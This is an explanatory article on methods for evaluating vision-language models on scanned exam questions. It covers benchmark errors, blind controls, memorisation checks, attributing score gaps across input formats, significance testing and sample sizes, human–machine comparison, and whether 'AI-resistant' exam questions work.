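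### When the reference text is wrong

Instead of transcribing pages, an evaluator can use the reference text of an existing benchmark. *OmniDocBench* (2024) provides this text for PDF pages, divided into blocks such as paragraphs, formulas and tables. *WeVisDoc* (2026) reports that the developers of PureDocBench, a newer benchmark, audited version 1.5 of OmniDocBench and confirmed errors in 2,580 of its 21,353 scored blocks, or 12 percent. The audit doesn't show how many errors remain in version 1.6.

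An error rate per block understates the risk for a whole question. If each question had four blocks, and each block had an independent 12 percent chance of an error, about 40 percent of questions (1 − 0.88⁴) would contain at least one error. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a single lost zero, as in question 7 of the earlier example, can change the answer.

A model loses points for copying a page correctly if the evaluator scores its transcription against reference text that contains errors. Using the same text as the clean input gives the model false information, which makes the page image look like the better format.

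*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces PureDocBench, avoids this problem by deriving each page's image and reference text from the same web code, so nobody had to read the text off an image. Language models wrote the code for all 1,475 pages. A model helped to extract the reference text, and people checked it.

The benchmark also shows that automatic transcription still needs checking. Among 58 models released up to September 2026, the best score on the clean images was 87.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 74.2. These scores combine text, formulas and tables, so they don't measure the share of characters transcribed correctly. But some mistakes would change the answer to an exam question. One program transcribed a total of $426,370 as $420,370. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed a growth rate of 11 percent as 112 percent on a digitally degraded page,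 although it had transcribed the number correctly from the clean page and a photograph.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in MMLongBench-Doc. In 26 cases, the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong. For example, one answer gave a fall of 60.3 percent without its minus sign. Zhang searched among questions that a capable system had answered confidently but received no credit for, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is unknown.

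A wrong answer key distorts a comparison of formats less than a wrong transcription does, because the key applies to every condition and much of its effect cancels out. It distorts the residual gap more. A strong model loses points for correct answers on questions that a weak model would often have missed anyway, and the resulting cap on its score looks like a limit of its ability.

### Answers that don't need the figure or the passage

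A high clean-input score is weak evidence that a model can read figures if the model also does well in a blind control, where it answers without the figures. How well models do in that control depends heavily on the type of question.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* contains a blind control, though probably an unintended one. Scanned PDFs usually have no stored text, so Qwen3-VL-8B had little more than the question when it was given only the stored text from these files. It answered 4.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 57.7 percent when it also got the page images. But on VMMU, models answered about half of the questions correctly without the figures, probably because those questions were multiple-choice, while the PDF questions called for a free answer.

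The instructions can also distort a blind control. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence was missing, it refused 27.7 percent of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, up from 6.2 percent. A low blind score under such an instruction may show only that the model is cautious. The prompt should require an answer in every condition.

Removing different parts of a question tests for different shortcuts:

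| What the evaluator removes | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| The figure | The text and general knowledge are enough |
| The reading passage | The options give away the answer, or the model remembers the exam |
| The question, but not the options | The correct option stands out, for example as the only true statement |

The Herald Business test with Korean literature questions belongs in the second row. The model's perfect score shows that a correct answer to these questions is poor evidence of reading comprehension, whether the model reasoned from the options or remembered the exam.

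To separate these explanations, an evaluator can restore the passage and edit it so that a different option becomes correct. A model that uses the passage should change its answer, while one that relies on memory probably won't. The same idea works with figures, so Question 7 could ask for the month in which deep water rises *less* easily, with the graph unchanged. A model that always picks the most typical-sounding option would get one version right and the other wrong.

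Memory could also have contributed to the advantage of text in *Not Search, but Scan*, because models may recognise typed text more readily than a picture of it. For some questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the error by editing a published paper. A model that remembers the original could notice the change without following the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got the highest score with text, perhaps partly because it is good at spotting its own edits.

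One way to test whether a model has memorised exam text is to give it the first half of a question and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, it has almost certainly seen the question. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the text. Another test is to compare how much typed text raises the score on an old exam and on a new one. If, for example, the gain is 14 points on an exam from three years ago and 5 points on one from this morning, up to 9 points of the older exam's gain may come from memory, provided that the two exams are similar in layout and difficulty.

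### How to check that two versions are equivalent

The check starts with two people transcribing each question independently. They shouldn't solve the question or look at the answer key. They should preserve underlining, superscripts and table rows, since a question about "the underlined phrase" makes no sense without the underlining. They should also note every decision, such as how they read a smudge or which graph they attached. Where their versions or decisions differ, the page was probably ambiguous, and a third person should settle the wording for all conditions.

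Two reviewers can then separately search the finished version for errors. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

Next, people should answer questions in both formats, but nobody should see the same question twice. With 60 questions and 40 volunteers, half of the volunteers could get questions 1 to 30 as page images and questions 31 to 60 as typed text, while the other half get the reverse. This gives 1,200 answers per format, so if people get about 70 percent right, an average difference of four points or more is unlikely to be chance. A single question has only 20 answers per format, and even a 25-point difference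 could be chance. The evaluator should therefore look closely at the questions with the largest differences as well as the average, because the average can hide changes when some questions become easier and others harder.

Equal human scores don't guarantee that the versions are equivalent for a model. If a program ran together the rows of a list numbered from 14 to 26, a person would probably still count 13 names. If people do equally well on both versions but a model does worse on the typed one, the evaluator should restore the lost structure and test the model again.

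The evaluator should run blind controls last, because they have to use the final wording. These controls present each typed question without its figure, and each figure description with the options but without the question. If people or models often pick the right option from a description without seeing the question, the description singles out the answer and needs rewriting. The evaluator then has to repeat every condition that uses that description. Questions that still differ between the two versions can count towards the model's overall score, but not towards the format effect.

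## How much of a score gap can be assigned to each difficulty?

With scores from several input conditions, an evaluator can split the distance to a perfect score into one part for each change of condition, plus the residual gap:

perfect − whole-page = (per-item − whole-page) + (clean-input − per-item) + (perfect − clean-input)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Korean exam, in points out of 50, this gives:

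50 − 14 = (28 − 14) + (34 − 28) + (50 − 34) = 14 + 6 + 16

Pro lost 36 points when given whole pages. It recovered 39 percent of that loss when Ga and Chang cropped the questions and another 17 percent when they typed out the text. Neither change recovered the other 44 percent, which is the residual gap.

The parts of a score gap always add up to the whole gap because the intermediate scores cancel out. This would happen with any scores, so it is not evidence that each part is assigned to the right difficulty. The size of each part also depends on chance and on which difficulty the evaluator removes first.

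### The order of the steps

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and the evaluator can take over segmentation, transcription or both. An invented model gets this many questions right:

| | Model transcribes | Evaluator transcribes |
|---|---|---|
| Model segments | 24 | 40 |
| Evaluator segments | 48 | 80 |

Fixing both segmentation and transcription adds 56 points. If the evaluator fixes segmentation first, segmentation accounts for 24 points and transcription for 32. If the evaluator fixes transcription first, transcription accounts for 16 points and segmentation for 40. The order of the fixes therefore determines which problem looks bigger, even though the model and the questions are the same.

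The reports differ because some questions need both fixes. One fix alone adds 24 points and the other alone adds 16. Another 16 points appear only when both fixes are in place, so whichever fix is applied last is credited with all of them.

This happens with real models too. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether models can learn a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. The main analysis measured how much poor reasoning lowered scores when models were given the correct attributes of each image, but measured the effect of poor perception with the model's own reasoning still in place. When the researchers compared correcting perception alone with correcting reasoning alone, the conclusion that reasoning was the larger problem held for 13 of the 16 models. Gemma 4 31B, one of the exceptions, scored 0.849 when it reasoned from correct attributes and 0.793 when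 a perfect solver worked from the model's own readings, so poor perception lowered its score at least as much as poor reasoning did.

### Averaging over all orders

One remedy is to average each difficulty's share over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to financial forecasts that change when several inputs change at once. In the invented exam, segmentation gets (24 + 40) ÷ 2 = 32 points and transcription gets (16 + 32) ÷ 2 = 24, which splits the 16 shared points equally between them.

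*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists four properties that characterise the Shapley value. For an exam, they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two fixes that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- Dummy player: a fix that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the evaluator adds the scores from two exams, each fix's shares add up too.

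Computing Shapley values requires a score for every combination of fixes, as in a full factorial design. Ga and Chang have three of the four scores needed for cropping and typing. The missing condition is roughly a full page of questions typed into a single prompt. If Pro had scored 14 points in that condition, no better than with page images, cropping's Shapley value would be 17 of the 20 points that Pro gained. If Pro had scored 34, cropping's value would be only 7. Cropping accounts for more of the gain than typing as long as the missing score is below 28. A score below 28 seems plausible for a model that had trouble with many questions at once, but nobody has tested it.

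An average can also hide what a decision-maker needs to know. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies the Shapley value to changes in a prompt, therefore also reports two numbers for each change: its effect alone and the loss when it is the only one missing. For segmentation in the invented exam, these are 24 and 40 points. A company that can afford only one improvement should look at the 24 instead of the Shapley value of 32, and one that already has perfect transcription and is considering adding cropping should look at the 40.

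*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) measures only effects of the first kind. It counts the failures that would be fixed if the model had better visual information but kept its own reasoning, and those that would be fixed if it had better reasoning but kept its own perception. The two counts may not add up to the total number of failures, because a question that needs both fixes is in neither count, and a question that either fix would correct is in both.

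### When every step has to succeed

A simple model explains where the shared points come from. Suppose a right answer requires the model to find the question, transcribe it, read the figure and reason correctly. *See, Think, Use* (2026) makes a similar assumption with three stages, in which a model has to see the evidence, think about it correctly and use it in the answer. If each step has its own success rate, the expected score is their product:

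score = segmentation × transcription × figure reading × reasoning

The invented exam follows this rule. The model finds half of the questions, transcribes 60 percent of those correctly, and gets through the remaining steps 80 percent of the time, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 percent. Perfect segmentation replaces the 0.5 with 1 and doubles the score, from 24 to 48 percent if transcription is still imperfect, or from 40 to 80 percent if the evaluator has already fixed it. Under this rule, the order of the fixes changes the gain in points but not the ratio, so both are worth reporting.

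The product model also provides a test of Ga and Chang's claim that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little from cropping because of weak reasoning. The table below shows three invented models that all find 40 percent of the questions on a full page and transcribe 80 percent of those correctly. They differ only in the later steps:

| Later steps | Whole-page | Per-item | Clean-input | With a correct description of the figure |
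|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 10% of figures, always reasons correctly | 3.2 | 8 | 10 | 100 |
| Reads all figures, reasons correctly 10% of the time | 3.2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Reads 90% of figures, always reasons correctly | 28.8 | 72 | 90 | 100 |

Cropping solves the same segmentation problem for all three models, but it adds 43 points for the model in the bottom row and less than 5 for the others. A small gain therefore means that some other step still fails, but it doesn't show which one. The perfect reasoner in the top row and the poor reasoner below it have identical scores in all three of the Korean study's conditions and differ only when given the oracle input.

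Real models do not follow the product rule exactly. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "composition failures", in which a model can extract the right information from an image and solve the problem from correct information in separate requests, but gets the answer wrong when it has to do both in one. The steps can also affect each other, since some models reason less when the question is an image.

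Models sometimes succeed after an earlier step seems to have failed. *VLAN* (2026), a benchmark for accessible navigation, checks whether a model names the right kind of obstacle and whether its planned movements succeed. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's movements succeeded in 24.6 percent of cases, and in about four fifths of those it had named the wrong kind of obstacle. It may have chosen a good path by luck, or noticed that something was in the way without identifying it. *VLAN* cautions against treating its categories as a full causal breakdown.

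### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice exam, a model that fails at some step can still pick the right option. If it solves a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ m. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

k = (score − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

With five options, this means subtracting 20 percentage points and dividing by 0.8. The results for the Korean exam, in percent, are:

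| Model | Whole-page, raw → corrected | Per-item, raw → corrected | Clean-input, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 → −15 | 18 → −2.5 | 20 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 → −7.5 | 16 → −5 | 22 → 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 → 10 | 56 → 45 | 68 → 60 |

The correction multiplies every difference by 1.25, so Pro's shares of the gap stay at 39, 17 and 44 percent, but the ratios between its scores change. Cropping doubled Pro's raw score and multiplied its corrected score by 4.5. That factor is sensitive to single answers, and would have been 18 if Pro had got one fewer three-point question right on the whole pages.

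Guessing also makes real differences hard to see near the bottom of the scale. With guessing, the perfect reasoner who reads 10 percent of figures would score about 23 percent from whole pages, 26 percent from crops and 28 percent from clean input. On a 20-question exam, that is 4.5, 5.3 and 5.6 right answers on average. Luck alone typically moves the count by about two, which is enough to hide both gains.

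The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, but Ga and Chang's item tables show that they were not. With cropped questions, Flash chose option 4 or 5 for 18 of the 20 questions, although those options were correct for only nine. Answering 5 every time would have earned 13 points, more than Flash or GPT-4o got in any condition. The corrected scores for these two models are only a rough guide, and the negative scores don't mean that cropping or typing repaired something. An evaluator can reduce the problem by shuffling the options between runs, or avoid most of it by asking for free-form answers.

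### Testing the change question by question

Pro answered 6 questions correctly from whole pages, 12 from crops and 14 with clean input. Whether these gains could be luck depends on which questions it answered correctly in each condition, as well as on the totals. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two such counts when the questions are the same in both conditions.

The test ignores questions with the same result in both conditions, since they favour neither format. With crops instead of whole pages, Pro gained seven questions (3, 8, 11, 12, 14, 18 and 20) and lost one (question 4). If the format made no difference, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes. One has no losses and eight have exactly one, so nine favour cropping at least as strongly as the real result. Another nine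 favour whole pages just as strongly. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 18 ÷ 256, or about 0.07. This p-value is above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

| Comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gained | Lost | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-page to per-item | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| Per-item to clean-input | 5 | 3 | 0.727 | 0.508 |
| Whole-page to clean-input | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 |

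The jump from 14 to 28 points is large, but an exact test leaves some doubt about whether it is more than noise (p = 0.07). The test gives the same p-value when it counts points instead of questions, which are worth two or three points each. The gain from typing out the text could easily be chance.

The last column uses the mid-p version of the test, which is less cautious than the exact version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, use a medical example with the same numbers as here, in which seven children developed a lung problem after a transplant and one lost it. They compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. A test with a 5 percent threshold may give false alarms up to 5 percent of the time, but with 10 to 30 pairs the exact test did so only 0.9 percent of the time on average, so it misses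 many real effects. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 8 ÷ 256, from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend it. An evaluator should choose the version before looking at the results, because the two can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they do here.

Cropping corrected two of GPT-4o's answers and made two others wrong. It corrected three of Flash's answers and made one wrong, with an exact p-value of 0.625. Neither result is evidence that cropping has no effect, because a test on so few changed answers would detect only a very large effect.

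### How many questions and runs does a 10-point effect need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for one model in two input conditions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent threshold, with the same number of runs and the same run-to-run variation in both conditions, it becomes:

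n ≈ 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of runs per question in each condition, and δ is the effect to detect (0.10 for 10 points). The term σ² measures how much a model's result on a single question varies between runs, and ω² measures how much the format's true effect varies between questions.

In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, and the success rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5. This makes σ² equal to 1/6 and ω² equal to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9 for ω², apparently an arithmetic slip.) The table shows what follows from these values:

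| Runs per condition | Questions needed to detect 10 points | Smallest detectable effect with 20 questions | Smallest detectable effect with 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 40 points | 23 points |
| 2 | 197 | 31 points | 18 points |
| 5 | 118 | 24 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 92 | 21 points | 12 points |

The first row is realistic for the Korean study because it implies that about 42 percent of results change between two single runs, and Pro's results changed on 8 of 20 questions at each step. One run on 20 questions can reliably detect only effects of about 40 points or more. The ten-page protocol, with 60 questions and five runs, could detect an effect of 14 points but would often miss one of 10.

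Extra runs help less and less because they reduce only the run-to-run variation. Even with unlimited runs, detecting a 10-point effect would take 66 questions. But this minimum applies only if the evaluator wants to generalize to other exams of this kind. If the question is whether cropping helps on these particular 20 questions, ω² drops out of the formula and 14 runs per condition are enough. A report should state which of these claims it makes. For instance, Pottanigari and colleagues give the variation between runs next to each score, but that figure covers only the model's randomness, not the choice of questions.

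Repeated runs may be more useful than Miller's example suggests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, on the same questions, scores usually varied more between runs than they did because of the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, a difference typically had to reach 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignored which questions each model got right. Matching the results question by question reduced this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models rather than one model with two formats, so an evaluator should estimate both kinds of variation in a small trial before choosing the number of runs.

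Miller advises against reducing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a lower temperature, a model may always get right a question it used to get right 60 percent of the time, and always fail one it used to get right 40 percent of the time. Repeated runs then agree more closely, but the differences between questions grow, and more runs can't average them out.

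*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompt. If cropping helps with one wording and not with another, testing a thousand questions with a single wording will give a precise but misleading answer. Spreading the runs over several wordings, with the same set in each condition, requires no extra runs.

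### Error bars for short exams

Miller recommends calculating error bars from the standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem and works well with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this makes the error bars too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, a 95 percent interval contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. If a model answers every question correctly, the standard error is zero, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain.

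For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Pro got 14 of 20 questions right with clean input, which gives a Wilson interval of 48 to 85 percent. For a model that gets all 20 right, the interval is 84 to 100 percent. For the difference between two conditions, they recommend a Bayesian method that pairs the results by question. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores this pairing.

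### Questions that share a page

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but one error can affect several questions on the same page. If a model merges a page's two columns, it may get every question on that page wrong.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary between samples when mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Questions on one exam page are much less alike than variants of one template, so sharing a page should increase the variation less.

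In the standard formula, *m* questions per page with a correlation ρ between their results increase the variance of the average score by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, compared with independent questions. If ρ were 0.2 on an exam with six questions per page, the factor would be 2, and 60 questions would give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. For a format effect, ρ has to measure how similarly the results of questions on the same page change between formats.

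The Korean exam has only four pages, so Pro's 20 whole-page answers came from four inputs. Pro got four of the first five questions right from whole pages but only two of the other fifteen. With crops, it again got four of the first five, but eight of the other fifteen, so the whole net gain from cropping came after question 5. Later questions may be harder to find or read, but Pro may also have handled the first page well and the others badly. In that case, the eight changed answers are not independent, and the p-value of 0.07 is too low.

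Statistical corrections for shared pages are unreliable with so few pages. When Qiu resampled whole groups, a common method, the 95 percent intervals with ten templates contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. Estimating the correlation from separate data worked better. An evaluator could also rearrange an exam's questions into new pages for each run, so that no question always has the same neighbours.

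### Testing many conditions at once

A protocol with eight conditions has seven differences between neighbouring conditions and 28 pairs to compare. If no format had any effect, 28 tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce 1.4 significant results on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, therefore corrects for all the comparisons in an analysis, including any a researcher might not have planned to report. It offers Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false alarm, and the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

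Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Sun and colleagues used it for their 60 comparisons of fonts and colours, and 38 remained significant. For Pro's three comparisons, it raises the mid-p value to 0.035 for whole pages against clean input and to 0.078 for whole pages against crops. Only the total gain remains significant, so the data support an effect of format on Pro better than they support any division of the gain between cropping and typing. If the correction also covers the six comparisons for Flash and GPT-4o, the smallest p-value rises to about 0.11 and none of the nine results is significant.

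An evaluator can avoid some of this loss by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. If Ga and Chang had announced beforehand that they would test whole pages against crops with the mid-p version, they would not have needed to correct its p-value of 0.039 for the other comparisons, although the problem of shared pages would remain.

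## What does a score from one input format say about capability?

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28, 56 or 68 percent on the same exam, depending on how Ga and Chang presented the questions. None of these is the model's true score, because people quote benchmark scores to support different claims, which require different input conditions.

### Three claims that need different conditions

One claim is that a model can do a task, meaning that it succeeds when the task is presented in at least one way. Evidence for this claim should come from the condition that helps the model most without giving away part of the answer. For Pro, that condition was clean input, where it scored 68 percent. Its score of 28 percent on whole pages doesn't contradict the claim.

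Luck also affects which condition scores highest. Suppose eight conditions make no difference to a model, and an evaluator runs each once with 60 questions. With the run-to-run variation in Miller's example, the highest of the eight scores would still be about 7.5 points above their average. Pyeon and colleagues could compare up to 144 combinations of model, input format and prompt language. Only one combination got full marks, but Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also scored at least 95, so a different model might have come first on another run. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the condition and reporting its score on the other half.

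Another claim is that a model will do something for its users. Testing this requires the inputs that users send and the tools and settings of the product they use. When Jung uploaded the exam PDFs, the prompt for Claude ended with "Solve them and tell me the answers." Such a test is too loosely controlled to measure a format effect, but it resembles what a student would do.

The two claims can rank models differently. Suppose 60 percent of users send whole pages, 30 percent send single questions and 10 percent type the text:

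| | Whole pages | Single questions | Typed text | Average for these users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 58 | 72 | 49 |
| Model B | 55 | 56 | 58 | 56 |

Model A can do more under the best presentation, but these users would get more right answers from Model B.

The third claim is that a model does better or worse than people. Supporting it requires a human score, a model score and a test that is fair to both.

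### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of *swim*. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with AI systems.

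Removing an obstacle to performance can reveal an ability or make its absence more credible. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and may drop things only because they have poor motor control. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more credible that he lacked the ability.

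Pro lost 72 points on whole pages and still lost 32 with clean input. The 32 points are better evidence of a real limit than the 72, though that limit may lie in figure reading as much as in reasoning.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and all of them can be adapted to exams:

- Limit the machine like a person. Researchers have passed images through a model of the human retina before a network classified them. In an exam, the evaluator could take away the calculator and programming tools that students don't have.
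- Limit people like the machine. One experiment showed people meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the network's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. In an exam, the evaluator could show people the page at 768 by 1086 pixels, the size at which GPT-4o probably received it. If they can't read it either, the whole-page score mostly reflects the shrinking.
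- Give each a suitable version of the task. Psychologists who study learning reward rodents with water and adults with money. In an exam, students could get paper and the model could get typed text with separate figures.

The human side of the comparison can be unfair too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. An evaluator who measures how far a model falls short of a perfect score risks this mistake. On the text-dominant version of MathVerse, GPT-4V was 45 points short of a perfect score but only 16.5 points short of the college students. Ga and Chang write that Pro's 68 percent approaches the level of high-performing examinees, but they give no student scores for comparison. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance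 in human and machine* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) points out that accurate claims about an algorithm's success need a careful comparison with people on the same task.

### Do task demands hold back some models more than others?

Psychologists use the term task demands for challenges in a test that have nothing to do with the ability it should measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, for example, while putting the same sums into a story adds task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They used 13 open models from 2024 or earlier, with one billion to 70 billion parameters, and measured four abilities in two ways each:

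| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | The model writes the next digits | Compare the probabilities the model gives to listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask the model which word comes next, then check the probability of the right word | Check its probability directly after the passage |
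| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask the model which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The gap between the methods tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers, but the evidence is weaker for grammar, where Holm's correction for four tests raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.09. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method gave better results earlier in training.

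These tests support the general idea that an awkward test can hide an ability, but they all used typed text, so they don't measure the effect of a crowded page. The models also lacked the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. That training probably makes the more demanding methods easier.

A less demanding method can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On questions like this, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, while larger models strongly preferred the tempting one. The small models preferred strange answers that were neither even more strongly, but the method compared only the right and tempting answers. This made the small models look better at the arithmetic than the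 larger ones when they weren't.

The choice of scale can also change which model appears to gain more. Hu and Frank compared accuracy scores by their log odds. If a weak model improves from 50 to 60 percent and a strong one from 90 to 95, the weak model gains more percentage points. But its odds of a right answer rise only 1.5-fold, from 1 to 1.5, while the strong model's odds rise 2.1-fold, from 9 to 19. An evaluator who reports that a format holds back weak models more should therefore state which scale was used.

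In the Korean study, the strongest model gained the most from cropping, which seems to contradict Hu and Frank's result. Both results can hold if the gain first rises and then falls with ability, because the weakest models still fail at a later step and the strongest have little left to gain. A small format effect can therefore mean that a model is either very weak or very strong.

### Is reading the page part of the ability?

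A serious objection to treating the page as an obstacle is that reading it is part of the task. A clerk who can add up invoices only after a colleague has retyped them can't do the job. Students also get the exam as crowded pages and have to find the questions themselves. On this view, when a person finds the question, types it out and attaches the right graph, the score reflects the work of both the person and the model, so it overstates what the model can do alone.

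The objection is right about claims that concern users. If people will photograph whole pages, an evaluator can't leave out the part of the work the model does badly. The objection also applies to comparisons with people, because a model that needs a helper has not matched a student who works alone.

It is weaker against the claim that a model can do something, because this claim allows for help. The amount of help matters, and so does what the helper needs to know. A ten-year-old who knows no earth science can crop a question or copy out its text. In the earlier example with the sea temperature graph, matching the curves to August and February takes some skill at reading graphs, and writing that the August water is strongly layered takes the knowledge the question tests. Pro's score doubled with help that a ten-year-old could give, so it is reasonable to take the higher score as showing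 what the model could do.

### What read-aloud tests can teach evaluators

Schools deal with a similar problem when they offer test accommodations, which are changes for students with a disability or another specific difficulty. A teacher might read a mathematics test aloud to students who have trouble reading. To judge whether this is fair, testers ask whether the help raises only the scores of those students or everyone's. In this invented example, the other students' scores could turn out in two ways:

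| Students | Printed test | Read aloud | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reading difficulties | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Others, first possibility | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Others, second possibility | 70 | 85 | 15 |

If the help removes an obstacle that only some students faced, the new scores are better measures of their mathematics. If it makes the test easier for everyone, perhaps because the teacher's emphasis gives hints, scores from the two versions no longer mean the same thing. Results often fall in between, and many testers accept an accommodation if the students who need it gain clearly more than the others, which they call a differential boost. A differential boost can be misleading when the other students already score near the maximum and have little room to improve.

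Whether a format change is fair also depends on the subject. Reading the questions aloud may be fair in a mathematics test, but reading the passage aloud in a reading test would remove the need for the skill that the test measures.

Typing out a question for a model is roughly like reading it aloud to a student, because the score then depends less on reading ability. An evaluator could group models by how accurately they transcribe the exam and check whether the least accurate group gains most from typed text. But models that transcribe poorly often reason poorly too, so the groups are hard to compare.

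Evaluators can use a cleaner method with models than testers can with students, because they can give one model a temporary reading difficulty. They show it a sharp image of each question, which it can transcribe perfectly, and a blurred one, which it can't. Suppose the model scores 70 percent with the sharp images, 50 percent with the blurred ones and 71 percent with typed text. Typed text then adds 21 points when the model has trouble reading and only 1 point when it doesn't, so it works like a fair accommodation.

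If the model instead scores 85 percent with typed text, 15 points more than with images it can read perfectly, typing must change something besides legibility. The model may write out more of its working, or the transcriber may have resolved an ambiguity. The evaluator should find out which before using the 85 percent as a measure of scientific ability.

### Exam questions written to defeat AI

Ga and Chang suggest that teachers can use the weaknesses of AI models to prevent cheating. They propose three kinds of "AI-resistant" question:

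- Unusual diagrams whose symbols follow a scientific rule, like the typhoon chart in question 13 or the planetary orbit in question 18.
- Calculations whose result the student then has to interpret, as in question 20.
- Questions like question 3, where background knowledge suggests a wrong answer and only a check of the diagram leads to the right one.

Their own results are weak support for this plan. These are Pro's answers to the four questions they name:

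| Question | Whole-page | Per-item | Clean-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | right | right |
| 13 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 18 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | right | right |

Question 13 was the only one Pro got wrong in every format. The evidence on calculation questions is especially thin, because only one of the 36 errors involved misunderstanding the result of a correct calculation, and that one is the sum of two half counts for GPT-4o.

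A question resists AI only if models fail it in every format that a student could try. A student who gets a wrong answer from a photographed page can crop the question, type it out or switch to another model. A teacher who hands out scans instead of typed text only adds a little work for a student who wants to cheat.

The proposal also became outdated quickly. The tests used models from May 2025, and 18 months later two models made no errors on the 2027 exam. Models that are cheaper to use can score almost as high; 이 lists 432.7 out of 450 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nobody designed that exam to defeat AI, so the results don't prove that AI-resistant questions are impossible. But it contains the same kinds of scientific diagram, and the perfect scores leave no known weakness for question writers to target.

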